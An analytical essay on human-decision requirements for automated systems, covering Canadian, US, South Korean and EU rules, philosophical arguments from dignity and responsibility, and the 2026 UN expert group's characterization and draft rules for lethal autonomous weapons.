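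### Canada, the United States and South Korea

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019 and which the government revised in June 2025, classifies systems by score. Before using a system to make or support an administrative decision, a department answers a questionnaire about the decision, the data, the people affected and how easily the effects can be reversed. The level depends on the score as a percentage of the maximum: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. At Levels I and II a machine may decide without direct human involvement, but at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

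Safeguards lower a system's impact score by 15% if the department earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing risk. A system at 55% would then fall below 50%, from Level III to Level II, and would no longer require a human decision. Rewarding good testing and consultation makes some sense, but neither replaces a person who can refuse.

The directive, Canada's clearest rule on human decisions, covers matters such as visa and benefit applications. It does not cover criminal sentencing, provincial hospitals or military targeting, the three uses for which people most often demand such a rule. A bill on high-impact AI in private companies lapsed in January 2025.

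In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that had separate categories for AI affecting rights and AI affecting safety. The new memorandum has a single category, "high-impact AI", for systems whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It also lists purposes that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical and law enforcement uses, but an agency can decide after review that a particular system is not. Agencies' duties for high-impact systems include testing before use, monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, unless they granted a waiver.

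An agency could argue that a score is not a "principal basis" because it is only one factor among several. The EU test leaves less room for this argument because it starts from what the maker designed the system to do. The memorandum could apply to a federal prison's risk tool or a veterans' hospital, but it does not cover private hospitals, national security systems or state courts, which pass most American sentences.

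South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and, unlike the Canadian and American rules, applies to private companies generally. It defines "high-impact" AI as systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed areas, which include healthcare, medical devices, loan decisions and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. Sentencing is not on the list, though broader wording about public decisions and individual rights might cover it. Companies must work out for themselves whether they are covered, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. Covered companies must have a risk management plan, give users explanations and provide human supervision. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Like the EU, South Korea exempts AI used solely for defence or national security.

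Only the Canadian rules require a person to make the decision for uses in the top categories. The others require supervision, or the means for it, but leave open whether anyone has to approve individual results.

### Do lists catch the wrong systems?

One complaint is that a list catches harmless tools, and the EU list does so in places. Software that drafts an order to pay an undisputed debt is high-risk, with no exemption, although a judge reviewing the order may have little to check beyond the amount. Defenders reply that high-risk status is not a ban, and that the duties are mostly testing and documentation that a careful maker would do anyway. That is a fair answer for a large company, but the duties are harder for a small one to meet. EU lawmakers have accepted part of the complaint by narrowing the definition of "safety component".

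The opposite complaint, that the list leaves too much out, is more serious for this subject. The health insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing. The European Commission says it does not cover software that checks whether a claim is valid, though it admits that the outcome might affect how a patient benefits from the insurance. Software that a private insurer uses to refuse claims could therefore avoid the stricter duties that apply to its pricing software. Court transcription is also outside the list, although the Commission accepts that mistakes in a transcript may affect fundamental rights.

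Annex III covers the pricing of health insurance but not the refusal to pay claims. There are good reasons to have a fixed list, but they do not explain this difference. Before spending money on development, makers can learn from a fixed list what they must do, whereas the meaning of a "significant effect" test may only become clear after a court case. The Commission also reviews the list every year, and the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions protect insurance customers whatever the list contains.

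Critics also object that the exemption lets companies decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk. In September 2023 more than 100 civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights, urged EU lawmakers to remove it, arguing that makers would have every incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. Under the Act, authorities can later demand the maker's reasoning, reclassify the system and impose fines if the maker misclassified it to avoid the rules. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the duty to register exempted systems, but the European Parliament and Council kept it in a shorter form, calling registration crucial for public accountability.

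Registration does less for accountability in policing, because police entries go into a part of the database that the public cannot see. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, which removes most of the danger that reoffending scores and triage rankers will be wrongly exempted. The danger is greater for court software that works on documents and law without evaluating a person. Its maker can call it preparatory, and if it has in fact been shaping judgments, an authority will learn this only by examining the file.

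## Arguments from dignity and responsibility

The duties that come with high-risk status are mostly meant to reduce errors, through testing to find mistakes and a supervisor to catch those that testing missed. If preventing errors were the only reason to require human control, the requirement would no longer be justified once machines made fewer mistakes than people. Some philosophers and lawyers would keep it even then, arguing that a machine's decision to kill or punish someone wrongs that person, or that it leaves nobody who can fairly be held responsible for the result.

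### The dignity argument

The argument from dignity has two premises:

1. Killing or punishing a person is permissible only if someone who grasps what it does to that person has judged it to be justified.
2. A machine grasps nothing of the kind.

So a machine may not make the decision. Neither premise mentions accuracy, which means that no test result could overturn the conclusion.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, made an early and full case for human control in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He separated the empirical question of whether a machine could make lethal decisions well enough from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. On the moral question, he argued that people have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a human has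 determined, in each case, that the force is legitimate. In his view, an officer can delegate authority to a private because the private is also a responsible person, whom the officer must then oversee. Nobody can delegate this authority to a machine, because it is not a responsible person.

Asaro finds support for this duty in the law of war. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and ICRC guidance sets three tests for that. The act must be likely to do enough harm, it must cause the harm directly, and its purpose must be to help one side against the other. Applying these tests involves working out what someone is doing and why. Proportionality is harder still to judge, because Asaro thinks the act of weighing civilian lives against a military objective partly sets their relative value. If he is right, a machine cannot be more accurate than a person,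 because there is no independent correct answer to compare their judgments with.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked in his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they would save lives overall. He called this an overriding consideration, because if it is wrong, no level of technical competence can justify using them. Heyns wanted a human being to take in the loss of each life. He also thought that soldiers, though capable of depravity, sometimes show more mercy than the law requires, while a machine calibrated to the legal minimum never would.

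The point about mercy is weaker than it looks, because an engineer can program a weapon to be stricter than the law. Heyns gave the example of a robot that fires only after someone has fired at it. But in his view, an engineer cannot program a person's decision to spare someone they were entitled to kill.

Heyns wrote more about the people targeted by autonomous weapons in later papers, which Sharkey (2018) summarises in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. Heyns argued that a person targeted by such a weapon becomes an object to destroy, with no chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. He added that the weapon also compromises the dignity of the people in whose name it kills, because they have given up the opportunity to make a moral decision.

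### Are the premises true?

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, American law professors who oppose a ban, complained that this kind of argument "stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not". Asaro replied that the principle is already implicit in the law, which is addressed to human agents throughout and requires them to deliberate.

That reply is not enough to support his conclusion. The Geneva Conventions were written for human soldiers because no other kind existed, and a rule that assumes a human reader does not by itself forbid the use of machines. Asaro's argument is stronger where the law requires a commander to weigh lives against military advantage, since a commander who leaves the weighing to software has arguably not done it.

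The claim that machines grasp nothing has also become harder to state. In 2012 Asaro wrote that no known system could draw insight from conflicting legal perspectives. Language models now write competent arguments for both sides of a case and can describe in detail what a death does to a family. If grasping a loss means describing it correctly, the claim is doubtful. Its defenders have to mean something else by grasping, such as having a conscience or being mortal. Heyns seems to have meant both when he wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality".

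This hardly matters for the weapons now in use, because software that matches a shape to a target profile does not understand a death in any sense.

### Bombs, shells and viruses

The best-known objection is that ordinary weapons respect dignity no more than autonomous ones do. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat writing in a personal capacity, made this objection on the ICRC's blog in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). She examined two accounts of dignity and found that neither distinguishes autonomous weapons from ordinary ones.

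Kant held that people have dignity, a worth beyond any price, because they can govern themselves by moral principles. Pop uses a looser version, in which dignity comes from the ability to make one's own choices. An autonomous weapon that kills people against their will destroys that ability, but so does a long-range missile or an air strike. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron treats dignity as a high rank, once reserved for the nobility and now due to everyone. On this account, it might be an insult to be killed by something of lower rank. Pop objects that a death from an animal or a virus would then violate dignity too, which seems absurd. She would rather keep the word out of the debate until people agree on what it means.

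The virus is a poor counterexample because dignity is about how people treat one another. Usually nobody has decided to send a virus, whereas an army that launches a weapon has chosen how to treat its enemies. The missile is a much better counterexample. The usual answer, set out in the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), is that the process matters as well as the result. Unlike the missile's target, the particular person whose presence set off the autonomous weapon was not chosen by anybody.

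A person who fires a missile may not consider each individual it will kill either. An artillery officer who shells a trench, for example, does not know who is in it. If the dignity argument requires someone to think about each individual who will die, it also rules out most artillery, torpedoes and much bombing. If thinking about the attack as a whole is enough, a commander who studies an area before sending an autonomous weapon into it may meet the requirement, and the human decision would lie in the deployment. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, accepted that humans remain in "the wider decision-making loop" even when a computer selects the target.

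Landmines raise the same difficulty, and the ICRC suggests that laying them could count as a primitive form of delegating the decision to kill. Its report also records the view that nobody can identify a clear point at which such a decision passes from a person to a machine. People who hold this view would agree on a minimum level of human control instead of looking for one, through supervision and limits on the target, area and time.

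The dignity argument best withstands this objection if it is treated as a matter of degree, depending on how much the person who launches the weapon knows about the people it will kill. A commander who sends a drone for ten minutes against a trench that scouts are watching has considered the soldiers in it about as much as the artillery officer did, so the argument has little force there. It is strong when a commander sends a drone to search a whole district for armed men for a day, because the commander has considered nobody in particular.

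### Would the victims care?

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that it makes little difference to the victims of a strike whether a human or a machine triggered it, since people under attack want above all to survive.

If strikes with a human decision killed ten bystanders in a month and an autonomous weapon doing the same job killed six, anyone who insisted on the human decision would have to justify the four additional deaths to the victims' families. Heyns would answer that some acts are wrong however many lives they save, as most people believe about torture. The comparison is imperfect, because torture adds a terrible harm that the prisoner would not otherwise suffer, whereas death is the same harm to a bystander whether a human or a machine decided on the strike.

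Asaro's more practical answer is that if a machine can distinguish civilians from combatants better than any soldier, the army can use it to advise soldiers. The four people survive, and a human still decides. This works only if there is time for advice and soldiers do not worsen the results by overruling the machine when it is right. Where either condition fails, as with missile defence, dignity and survival conflict again.

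A soldier who is trying to surrender needs the enemy to see a person who has stopped fighting, both for the sake of dignity and to survive. According to the ICRC, sensor data may look much the same for a soldier laying down a rifle and raising their hands as for one about to shoulder it and attack. Some states take a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, take it as a wish to negotiate.

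Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield who supports a ban, concludes that autonomous weapons can violate human dignity but that other weapons and technologies do too. She advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. Rosert and Sauer (2019) recommend nearly the opposite in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*. They would put dignity ahead of the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because engineers may one day solve that problem but cannot remove an objection of principle. This is a sensible tactic, but it rests the campaign on the premise that opponents find easiest to reject.

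### What the ICRC's case rests on

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and has given different reasons for this at different times. It told a UN expert meeting that moral responsibility for decisions to kill "cannot be delegated to machines". Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, based the proposed prohibition on ethics and the need to protect civilians and soldiers who are no longer fighting. The ICRC's recent position paper excludes ethics from its scope and argues from law.

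The legal case starts from how quickly a person's status can change. Within seconds, a fighter may surrender or collapse from a wound just before the strike, after a human last assessed whether it would be lawful. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons used in swarms could go on striking soldiers who were already helpless until there were no survivors. That could break the old rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that nobody will be left alive.

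ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds two reasons unrelated to the battlefield. Police might use the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them.

These arguments don't depend on dignity, so a government that finds the concept too vague can still accept the ICRC's conclusion. But part of the case depends on what the technology can do. A weapon that reliably recognised surrender and injury would weaken the argument from changing status, though not the concerns about police and criminals.

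The line between people and objects also fits the legal case better than it fits the dignity argument. A tank remains a tank an hour after launch, so a commander can judge in advance that it will be a lawful target. But tanks and trucks usually have people inside them. When a Hornet picks out a truck on a Russian supply road, the driver may die without anyone having considered the driver. Taken literally, the dignity argument is an objection to that strike too, though the ICRC's proposed ban would not cover it. The argument does not apply to a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because nobody is inside them.

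In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit and humanitarian worker, gives a different argument for a ban. He takes Pope Leo XIV's call to "disarm" artificial intelligence literally, and warns that automated force will fall hardest on the people least able to build it or resist it. This objection is about equality, and it also applies to remote-controlled drones, whose operators are out of reach too, so it cannot by itself show that the human decision is what matters.

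### Judges who could be defendants

Asaro thinks his argument applies to courts without much change. Under the heading "Justice cannot be automated", he describes due process as a right to question the rules, to dispute whether they fit the case and to appeal to human understanding. He would not accept replacing the judge with software, however well it performed. Software may help with the work, but the official who determines someone's rights has to be human.

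This has the same weak point as the dignity argument for weapons, since it depends on what machines can understand. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, found a way round the problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They expect the argument that humans catch machines' errors to wear thin as technology improves, and base theirs on democratic equality instead:

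1. In a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves.
2. A machine cannot stand trial or go to prison.
3. So a machine should not judge people, even if it would reach the same verdicts.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict could in principle later be tried by other jurors under the same law. This gives the juror a reason to take the decision seriously, but their argument does not depend on juries reaching better verdicts. They think that when the roles are reversible, a conviction is something citizens do to one another as equals, and therefore a form of self-government. On their account, the legal system will be ready for robots to act as judges once they can also be defendants.

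The advantage of this argument over Asaro's version is that it does not depend on what machines understand, since even a language model that understood prison life perfectly would never serve a sentence.

Many human judges fail the test if the roles must be reversible in practice. An immigration judge who is a citizen cannot be deported, and a wealthy judge is very unlikely to be charged with sleeping rough. If the roles only have to be reversible in principle, almost any citizen passes, but the guarantee is weak for a defendant whose life is nothing like the judge's. Even a weak guarantee excludes machines, which is enough for the argument, but the benefit to the defendant is harder to see.

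Under role-reversibility, the report a judge reads may include a risk score, as long as the judge decides the sentence. The argument is therefore a reason to have a human decide each case, but not to ban the tools. It is harder to apply to war, because enemies are not fellow citizens governing themselves, and a drone operator thousands of kilometres from the front is unlikely to end up in the target's position.

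### Huq's case against a general right

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considered whether a right to a human decision for people facing prison would also cover people applying for a visa or a tax refund. He examined four possible justifications and concluded that none supports a general right.

One justification for a general right to a human decision is accuracy across the whole population, but machines will sometimes decide more accurately. Another is people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons. A third is that machines treat people as members of a group instead of as individuals. But human officials often fall short on both counts too. Many decide on paper without meeting anyone, give reasons that may not be their real ones, and rely on generalisations. The last justification is that machine decisions can have harmful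 side effects on other people, but Huq thinks this too does not support a general right.

He would set limits based on what predictive tools can technically do. Within those limits, he proposes a different right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision". Someone with a bad score could then challenge the tool's quality and its treatment of different groups, rather than simply getting a human decision-maker who might be worse.

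For benefits, licences and most paperwork, Huq's proposal is probably better for the applicant than a hurried official. Sentencing is different, for a reason that his own approach brings out. How likely a defendant is to reoffend is a prediction, and researchers can check it against what happens. How much punishment a burglary deserves is not a prediction, and no later event could show that a machine had got it right. Huq's argument therefore leaves room for a narrow right to a human decision about punishment, which is also the area where role-reversibility is most plausible. (The reasons that judges have to give belong to the law of sentencing, and they matter here only because a defendant can use them to contest the decision.)

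### Why treatment is different

Neither version of the argument fits ordinary medicine well. A surgeon is trying to help the patient, usually with the patient's consent, and a patient may reasonably prefer the more accurate diagnosis, whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. Heyns made a similar distinction, noting that robots already affect matters of life and death through surgery and rescue work, but do not decide to kill in any of these cases.

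An unconscious patient cannot consent, but most people would want to survive, so it would be odd for a relative to insist on a slower human diagnosis out of respect for the patient's dignity.

The argument has more force when a decision goes against the patient. Suppose two people need the last intensive-care bed and software ranks one below the other. The person who loses bears a grave loss for someone else's sake, though not as a punishment, and has some claim to an explanation from a human being. An insurer's refusal to pay is similar. Asaro lists denial of healthcare, along with deportation and eviction, among decisions to which arguments like his might apply, but he does not develop the argument for that case. A reasonable reading is that a person should decide on refusals and rationing, or at least hear urgent appeals, while a machine may diagnose and approve.

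### The responsibility gap

The second family of arguments is about who is to blame when something goes wrong. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which was about learning machines in general. People normally blame a machine's operator or maker for what it does, because they assume that one of them could control it. But when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its behaviour may depend on experience that neither of them chose or could foresee. Matthias argued that it is then unfair to blame either.

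Robert Sparrow, another co-founder of the robot arms control committee, turned this into an argument against weapons in *Killer robots* (2007). It runs roughly as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could foresee or control.
3. If a weapon truly chooses its own targets, neither the programmer nor the commander can foresee or control the choice.
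4. The weapon cannot take responsibility itself, because nobody can punish a machine.
5. So an army may not use it.

The responsibility gap exists only when everyone has acted with proper care and the weapon still kills people it should not have killed. A commander who sends a weapon into a crowded market, or a company that hides a known fault, can be blamed for the deaths that follow.

The argument is also limited to machines whose actions no one can foresee but which are too simple to blame. Sparrow's later *Robots and respect* distinguishes a minimal sense of autonomy, in which a weapon performs some significant operation without direct human oversight, from the strongest sense, in which it is a moral agent responsible for its own actions. A weapon that is autonomous only in the minimal sense may be quite predictable, in which case the commander can answer for it, while a true moral agent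 could answer for itself.

Heyns questioned whether anyone could be held responsible in practice for what an autonomous weapon does. A commander is criminally responsible for a subordinate's crime only if the commander knew or should have known of it and failed to act, and it is unclear whether an officer could understand a weapon's programming well enough to meet that test. Victims might be able to sue the manufacturer under product liability, but they would have to bring the case from another country, often with no money. Heyns wrote that if nobody could suitably be held responsible, the weapon should count as unethical and unlawful.

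### Who could answer instead

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the claim that commanders lack control. They may not control how the weapon behaves after launch, but they can control whether it causes harm at all by deciding whether to send it. Commanders are often responsible for their soldiers' actions in the same way, without choosing each shot. The argument seems right for the day-long hunt across a district, because an officer who launched the weapon without knowing what it would attack took the risk knowingly. It is less convincing when the officer had good test results and sound intelligence, and the weapon failed in a way nobody had seen before.

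Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016), in *Just war and robots' killings*, accept that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill people without anyone being to blame, but deny that this makes the weapons impermissible. People already live with technologies that occasionally kill someone through nobody's fault. Engineers build bridges to withstand all but the rarest floods. If a bridge collapses in an ordinary flood, the builders are to blame, but if the flood was worse than the standard required them to plan for, there may be no one to blame. In their view, the permissibility of a weapon depends on whether it distributes risk fairly, and governments have a duty to regulate its design so that it does.

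That is a strong reply to Sparrow, because it shows that a death for which no one is to blame is not always a scandal. But the people who might drown also use the bridge, and their own government set the standard. Civilians near a battlefield get no benefit from the enemy's weapon and had no say in how often it may fail. A fair standard for weapons would have to be one these civilians could accept, perhaps because the weapon put them at less risk than the alternatives, and an army cannot simply declare that its weapon meets that standard.

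States can answer too. A government can owe compensation for an unlawful strike even when no individual was at fault, just as an employer can owe it for a faulty machine. Heyns suggested relying more on state responsibility, and listed other measures:

- assigning responsibility to someone before the weapon is used;
- recording what the weapon does and reviewing the footage after every lethal use;
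- dividing responsibility among the people involved.

These measures deal with payment and investigation. They do not meet the demand that somebody deserve blame for each wrongful death, but probably no rule could, since human soldiers also kill civilians by honest mistake. The responsibility argument is therefore a good reason to require clear liability and records that investigators can use. It supports a ban only on weapons so unpredictable that no one could responsibly launch them, and the law of war arguably already forbids those.

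### The moral crumple zone

Assigning responsibility in advance risks placing it on someone who could do nothing to prevent the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame in the same way, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers.

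One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, then returned control to them in the dark with confusing instruments. She also discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Public accounts focused on the operators' errors, although the control room had misled them about the state of a valve.

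A later prosecution shows how hard it can be to separate real fault from displaced blame. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its software had failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose phone had been streaming a television show, but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault for not watching the road, but she was also the only person to face a criminal penalty, even though many other people had designed the system.

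The same could easily happen to the drone operator who has six seconds to approve each strike. Formally, there is no responsibility gap, because a person pressed the button. Asaro wrote in 2012 that a poorly trained person who has to approve a stream of targets without time or information may be "no better than an automaton", and that building a system that puts people in that position is itself irresponsible. A rule that requires a human decision in each case, without ensuring the training, time and information needed to make it, assigns responsibility to the most junior person available.

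Judges are less likely to be unfairly blamed for a system's mistakes, because they usually have time to think and in many countries cannot be sued for a bad sentence. When a score is wrong, the defendant, not the judge, is likely to suffer, and may need to establish whether the fault was a clerk's typing mistake, the vendor's model or the judge's reading of the score. An effective appeal matters more than liability here, because a higher court can shorten a sentence without finding anyone to blame.

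A triage nurse is much more exposed to blame. If the nurse ignores an alert and the patient dies, the hospital's records show that the software was right, and a nurse who follows a wrong alert has still made the final decision. The hospital chose the software and set the staffing levels that determine the nurse's time with each patient, so its share of the liability should match that control. A hospital can pay damages without anyone first deciding whether the nurse deserved blame. The responsibility argument therefore supports clear liability in healthcare and gives little reason to exclude accurate software.

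## Which weapons count as autonomous and what the draft rules require

The GGE, the expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted a "set of elements of an instrument" by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of drafting. Diplomats had to turn arguments about dignity, responsibility and the law of war into wording that 128 states could accept. The elements are not binding, but any later treaty will probably start from them. They also contain the first description of a lethal autonomous weapon system that the United States, Russia, China and India have all accepted.

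Diplomats call this description a characterization, not a definition, and paragraph 25(c) of the report leaves states free to change it later.

### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

Paragraph 25 covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, and kill someone in doing so, without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari calls this wording a mixed success because it is detailed but leaves important questions open.

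One disputed question is which components count as part of the weapon. They must be "operating together" with it, whereas earlier drafts required them to be "functionally integrated". Sari gives the example of a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two do operate together. The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the new phrase means the same as the old one and avoids a term that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. In a network, one drone may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and the nearest launcher may fire. These roles change as the battle moves, so nobody could list the parts of the autonomous weapon in advance.

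The boundary matters because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to check whether new weapons are lawful. If a sensor counts as part of a weapon merely because it could feed data to one, states may have to review the sensor too, and Sari finds it unclear whether the group intended that. The grammar of paragraph 25 allows a narrower reading, in which the combination as a whole must be capable of the attack, whatever each part can do alone, but this reading also leaves unclear where the combination ends.

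The words "capable of" mean that a weapon can count as autonomous whatever its purpose. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch put on record shortly before the adoption that the characterization does not depend on a system's intended purpose or main function, and that the group had considered proposals to make it do so but had not adopted them. A gun sold purely for defence, or a drone whose crew always steer it by hand, therefore counts if it can find and attack targets unaided. An army can't exempt a weapon by promising never to use its automatic setting.

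A system counts as autonomous only if it does all three of the following: identify, select and engage a target. Roughly, identifying means recognising something as a possible target, selecting means choosing it for attack, and engaging means using force against it. Paragraph 25 does not define these terms, which makes them hard to apply to simple weapons such as mines.

The phrase about loss of life seems to have narrowed the definition late in the drafting. The CCW GGE on LAWS's rolling text of 18 December 2025 mentioned loss of life only to make clear that a weapon still counted if someone used it just to damage objects or cause injury. The adopted version puts loss of life in the main sentence. According to in den Bosch, however, the test is whether the system can kill, so paragraph 25 covers a system that can, even when it attacks an unstaffed radar. This test would exclude a device that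 could only jam a drone's signal or catch it in a net, but would include almost anything with a warhead.

In the remaining phrase, human intervention cannot include switching the weapon on, because then no weapon would count as autonomous. Under paragraph 25(a), a weapon still counts as autonomous if people give it a set of potential targets before launch, or characteristics such as the shape of a tank, and it works out which objects to attack. A further sentence treats a "specific group of targets" differently. In den Bosch explained that this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. By implication, a weapon they send against that formation does not count as autonomous.

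This exception is the weakest part of paragraph 25. If the brigade's swarm of drones reaches a tank formation that has already scattered, the drones have to decide which tanks to follow and whether a tank three kilometres away still belongs to the group. Under the Chair's example, the swarm seems to fall outside the characterization because people chose the formation. It would fall inside if the brigade had ordered it to attack any tank in the valley. But the swarm has the same capabilities under both orders, so a lawyer who took "capable of" literally would count it both times. In den Bosch's instruction to read the sentences "together and consistently" does not settle which reading is correct.

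### Five weapons under the characterization

A pressure mine kills without anyone operating it, but it is doubtful that it "identifies" and "selects" its victim, because the plate responds in the same way to a soldier, a farmer or a cow. Paragraph 25 covers the mine only if identifying can mean responding to a signal that stands for a target, without any recognition of what the object is. That broader reading fits the ICRC's view of mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A sea mine that detects the engine noise of one class of warship counts more clearly, because it tells ships apart.

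A ship's **missile defence gun** in automatic mode detects incoming missiles, ranks them and fires. The characterization covers it because it can fire without a sailor doing anything, even if a sailor is ready to press the stop button. The gun protects the crew and mostly hits objects with nobody inside, but it is still covered because it could also shoot down an aircraft and kill the pilot. It is one of the oldest and least controversial autonomous weapons. Including it is reasonable because the characterization bans nothing and only determines which weapons the other paragraphs apply to.

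Whether a loitering munition counts as autonomous depends on its software. A Hornet, for example, counts if it can find a truck on a supply road by itself, even on a flight where a pilot steers it all the way. Other states could not tell whether the rules applied without seeing the software.

The Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia is harder to classify because, according to the Ukrainian account, people chose the petrol station and left the software to pick out the propane tanks. Russia could argue that the tanks at one particular station are a specific group of targets determined by its planners. The better argument is that the software recognised propane tanks as a class and could have done so at any station. But states would want a characterization that settles such a case without a dispute over which sentence applies.

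A drone that loses its link and only stays locked on a truck its operator has already picked falls outside paragraph 25, because a person identified and selected the target, even though the machine engages it. If the truck passes behind a barn and two trucks come out, software that can search for its target again has to identify and select one of them. A drone with that software counts as autonomous under the capability test, even if it hits the right truck. A manufacturer could therefore change a drone's classification with a software update.

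A target-recommendation system is outside paragraph 25 if a person approves every strike, because the person intervenes between the selection and the attack. The characterization sets no standard for the approval, so even a six-second approval is enough. The exclusion no longer applies if the system has a setting that sends its choices straight to a weapon, because the software and the weapon can carry out a complete attack together, whether or not anyone has ever turned the setting on.

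### The rules for weapons that count

The draft rules prohibit some uses of autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Several of the prohibitions restate existing law. They ban using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, and using any that are inherently indiscriminate or by their nature cause unnecessary suffering. The prohibition most relevant to autonomy bans using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as international humanitarian law (IHL) requires in the circumstances.

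Under that test, a commander may use the weapon only if they can both foresee what kinds of object it will strike and keep those strikes within limits. Singapore pointed out during the talks that the law concerns what can be foreseen at the time of the decision and does not require perfect prediction. The result also depends on the circumstances, so the same drone might pass the test over open sea and fail it over a town.

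No autonomous weapon is completely predictable, because what it does depends on surroundings that nobody controls. A working paper before the CCW GGE (2019) suggested that limits on task, time and area could partly reduce this uncertainty. It called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate the weapon "absolute minimum requirements", but warned that even timely intervention was "no panacea".

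The December rolling text turned this idea into measures. States should:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethics;
- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it can undertake autonomously;
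- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Without limits, a drone hunting armoured vehicles with several small missiles could attack anything its software accepts as a target until it runs out of missiles or fuel. If the commander limits it to 20 minutes, four square kilometres and two engagements, the worst outcome is much easier to work out, because it can attack at most two wrong vehicles, in an area that scouts may just have searched. The cap on engagements is needed as well as the other limits because a large swarm could make dozens of mistakes in 20 minutes.

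This calculation assumes that the drone will keep the settings it took off with. If its software learns during the flight to target lorries as well as tanks, or extends its own search area, the drone carries out a mission the commander did not approve. The bar on a system changing its own mission is therefore more important than its place halfway down a list suggests.

As the ICRC told the group, even the December measures set no numerical limits, such as a maximum area or time. In its view, the measures also reflect what armed forces already do with existing weapons, so states had little reason to treat them as optional.

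### What changed between December and September

In den Bosch's drafts changed repeatedly during 2026, and again in the last hours before adoption. The table compares the December text with the outcome.

| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Components | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" |
| Effects that people cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Kept |
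| Making, acquiring or transferring systems that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" | Deleted |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
| Ethics | Due regard | Deleted |
| Number of engagements | Limited | Missing from the draft in the final week |
| Targets | Military objects only | Restriction deleted |
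| Deactivation | In time, or through a built-in mechanism | Not among the losses that states listed afterwards |
| System changing its own mission | Barred if the change is significant | Probably deleted on the last day |
| Legal review of new weapons | States should conduct it | Kept, according to each state's own obligations |
| Review of modified weapons | States should conduct it | Deleted |
| Testing | Includes realistic simulations | Requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and effects, with less on how to test it |
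| Accountability | Principles, training and investigations | Principles kept, less on how to apply them |

Before the phrase "human judgement and control" was reordered, "human" described both nouns, and Israel objected that readers could take this to mean a person controlling the weapon throughout its operation. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript also records Britain's view that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a lawful attack may need. Under the new wording, a boundary programmed into a drone can count as control, as long as a person used judgement in setting it.

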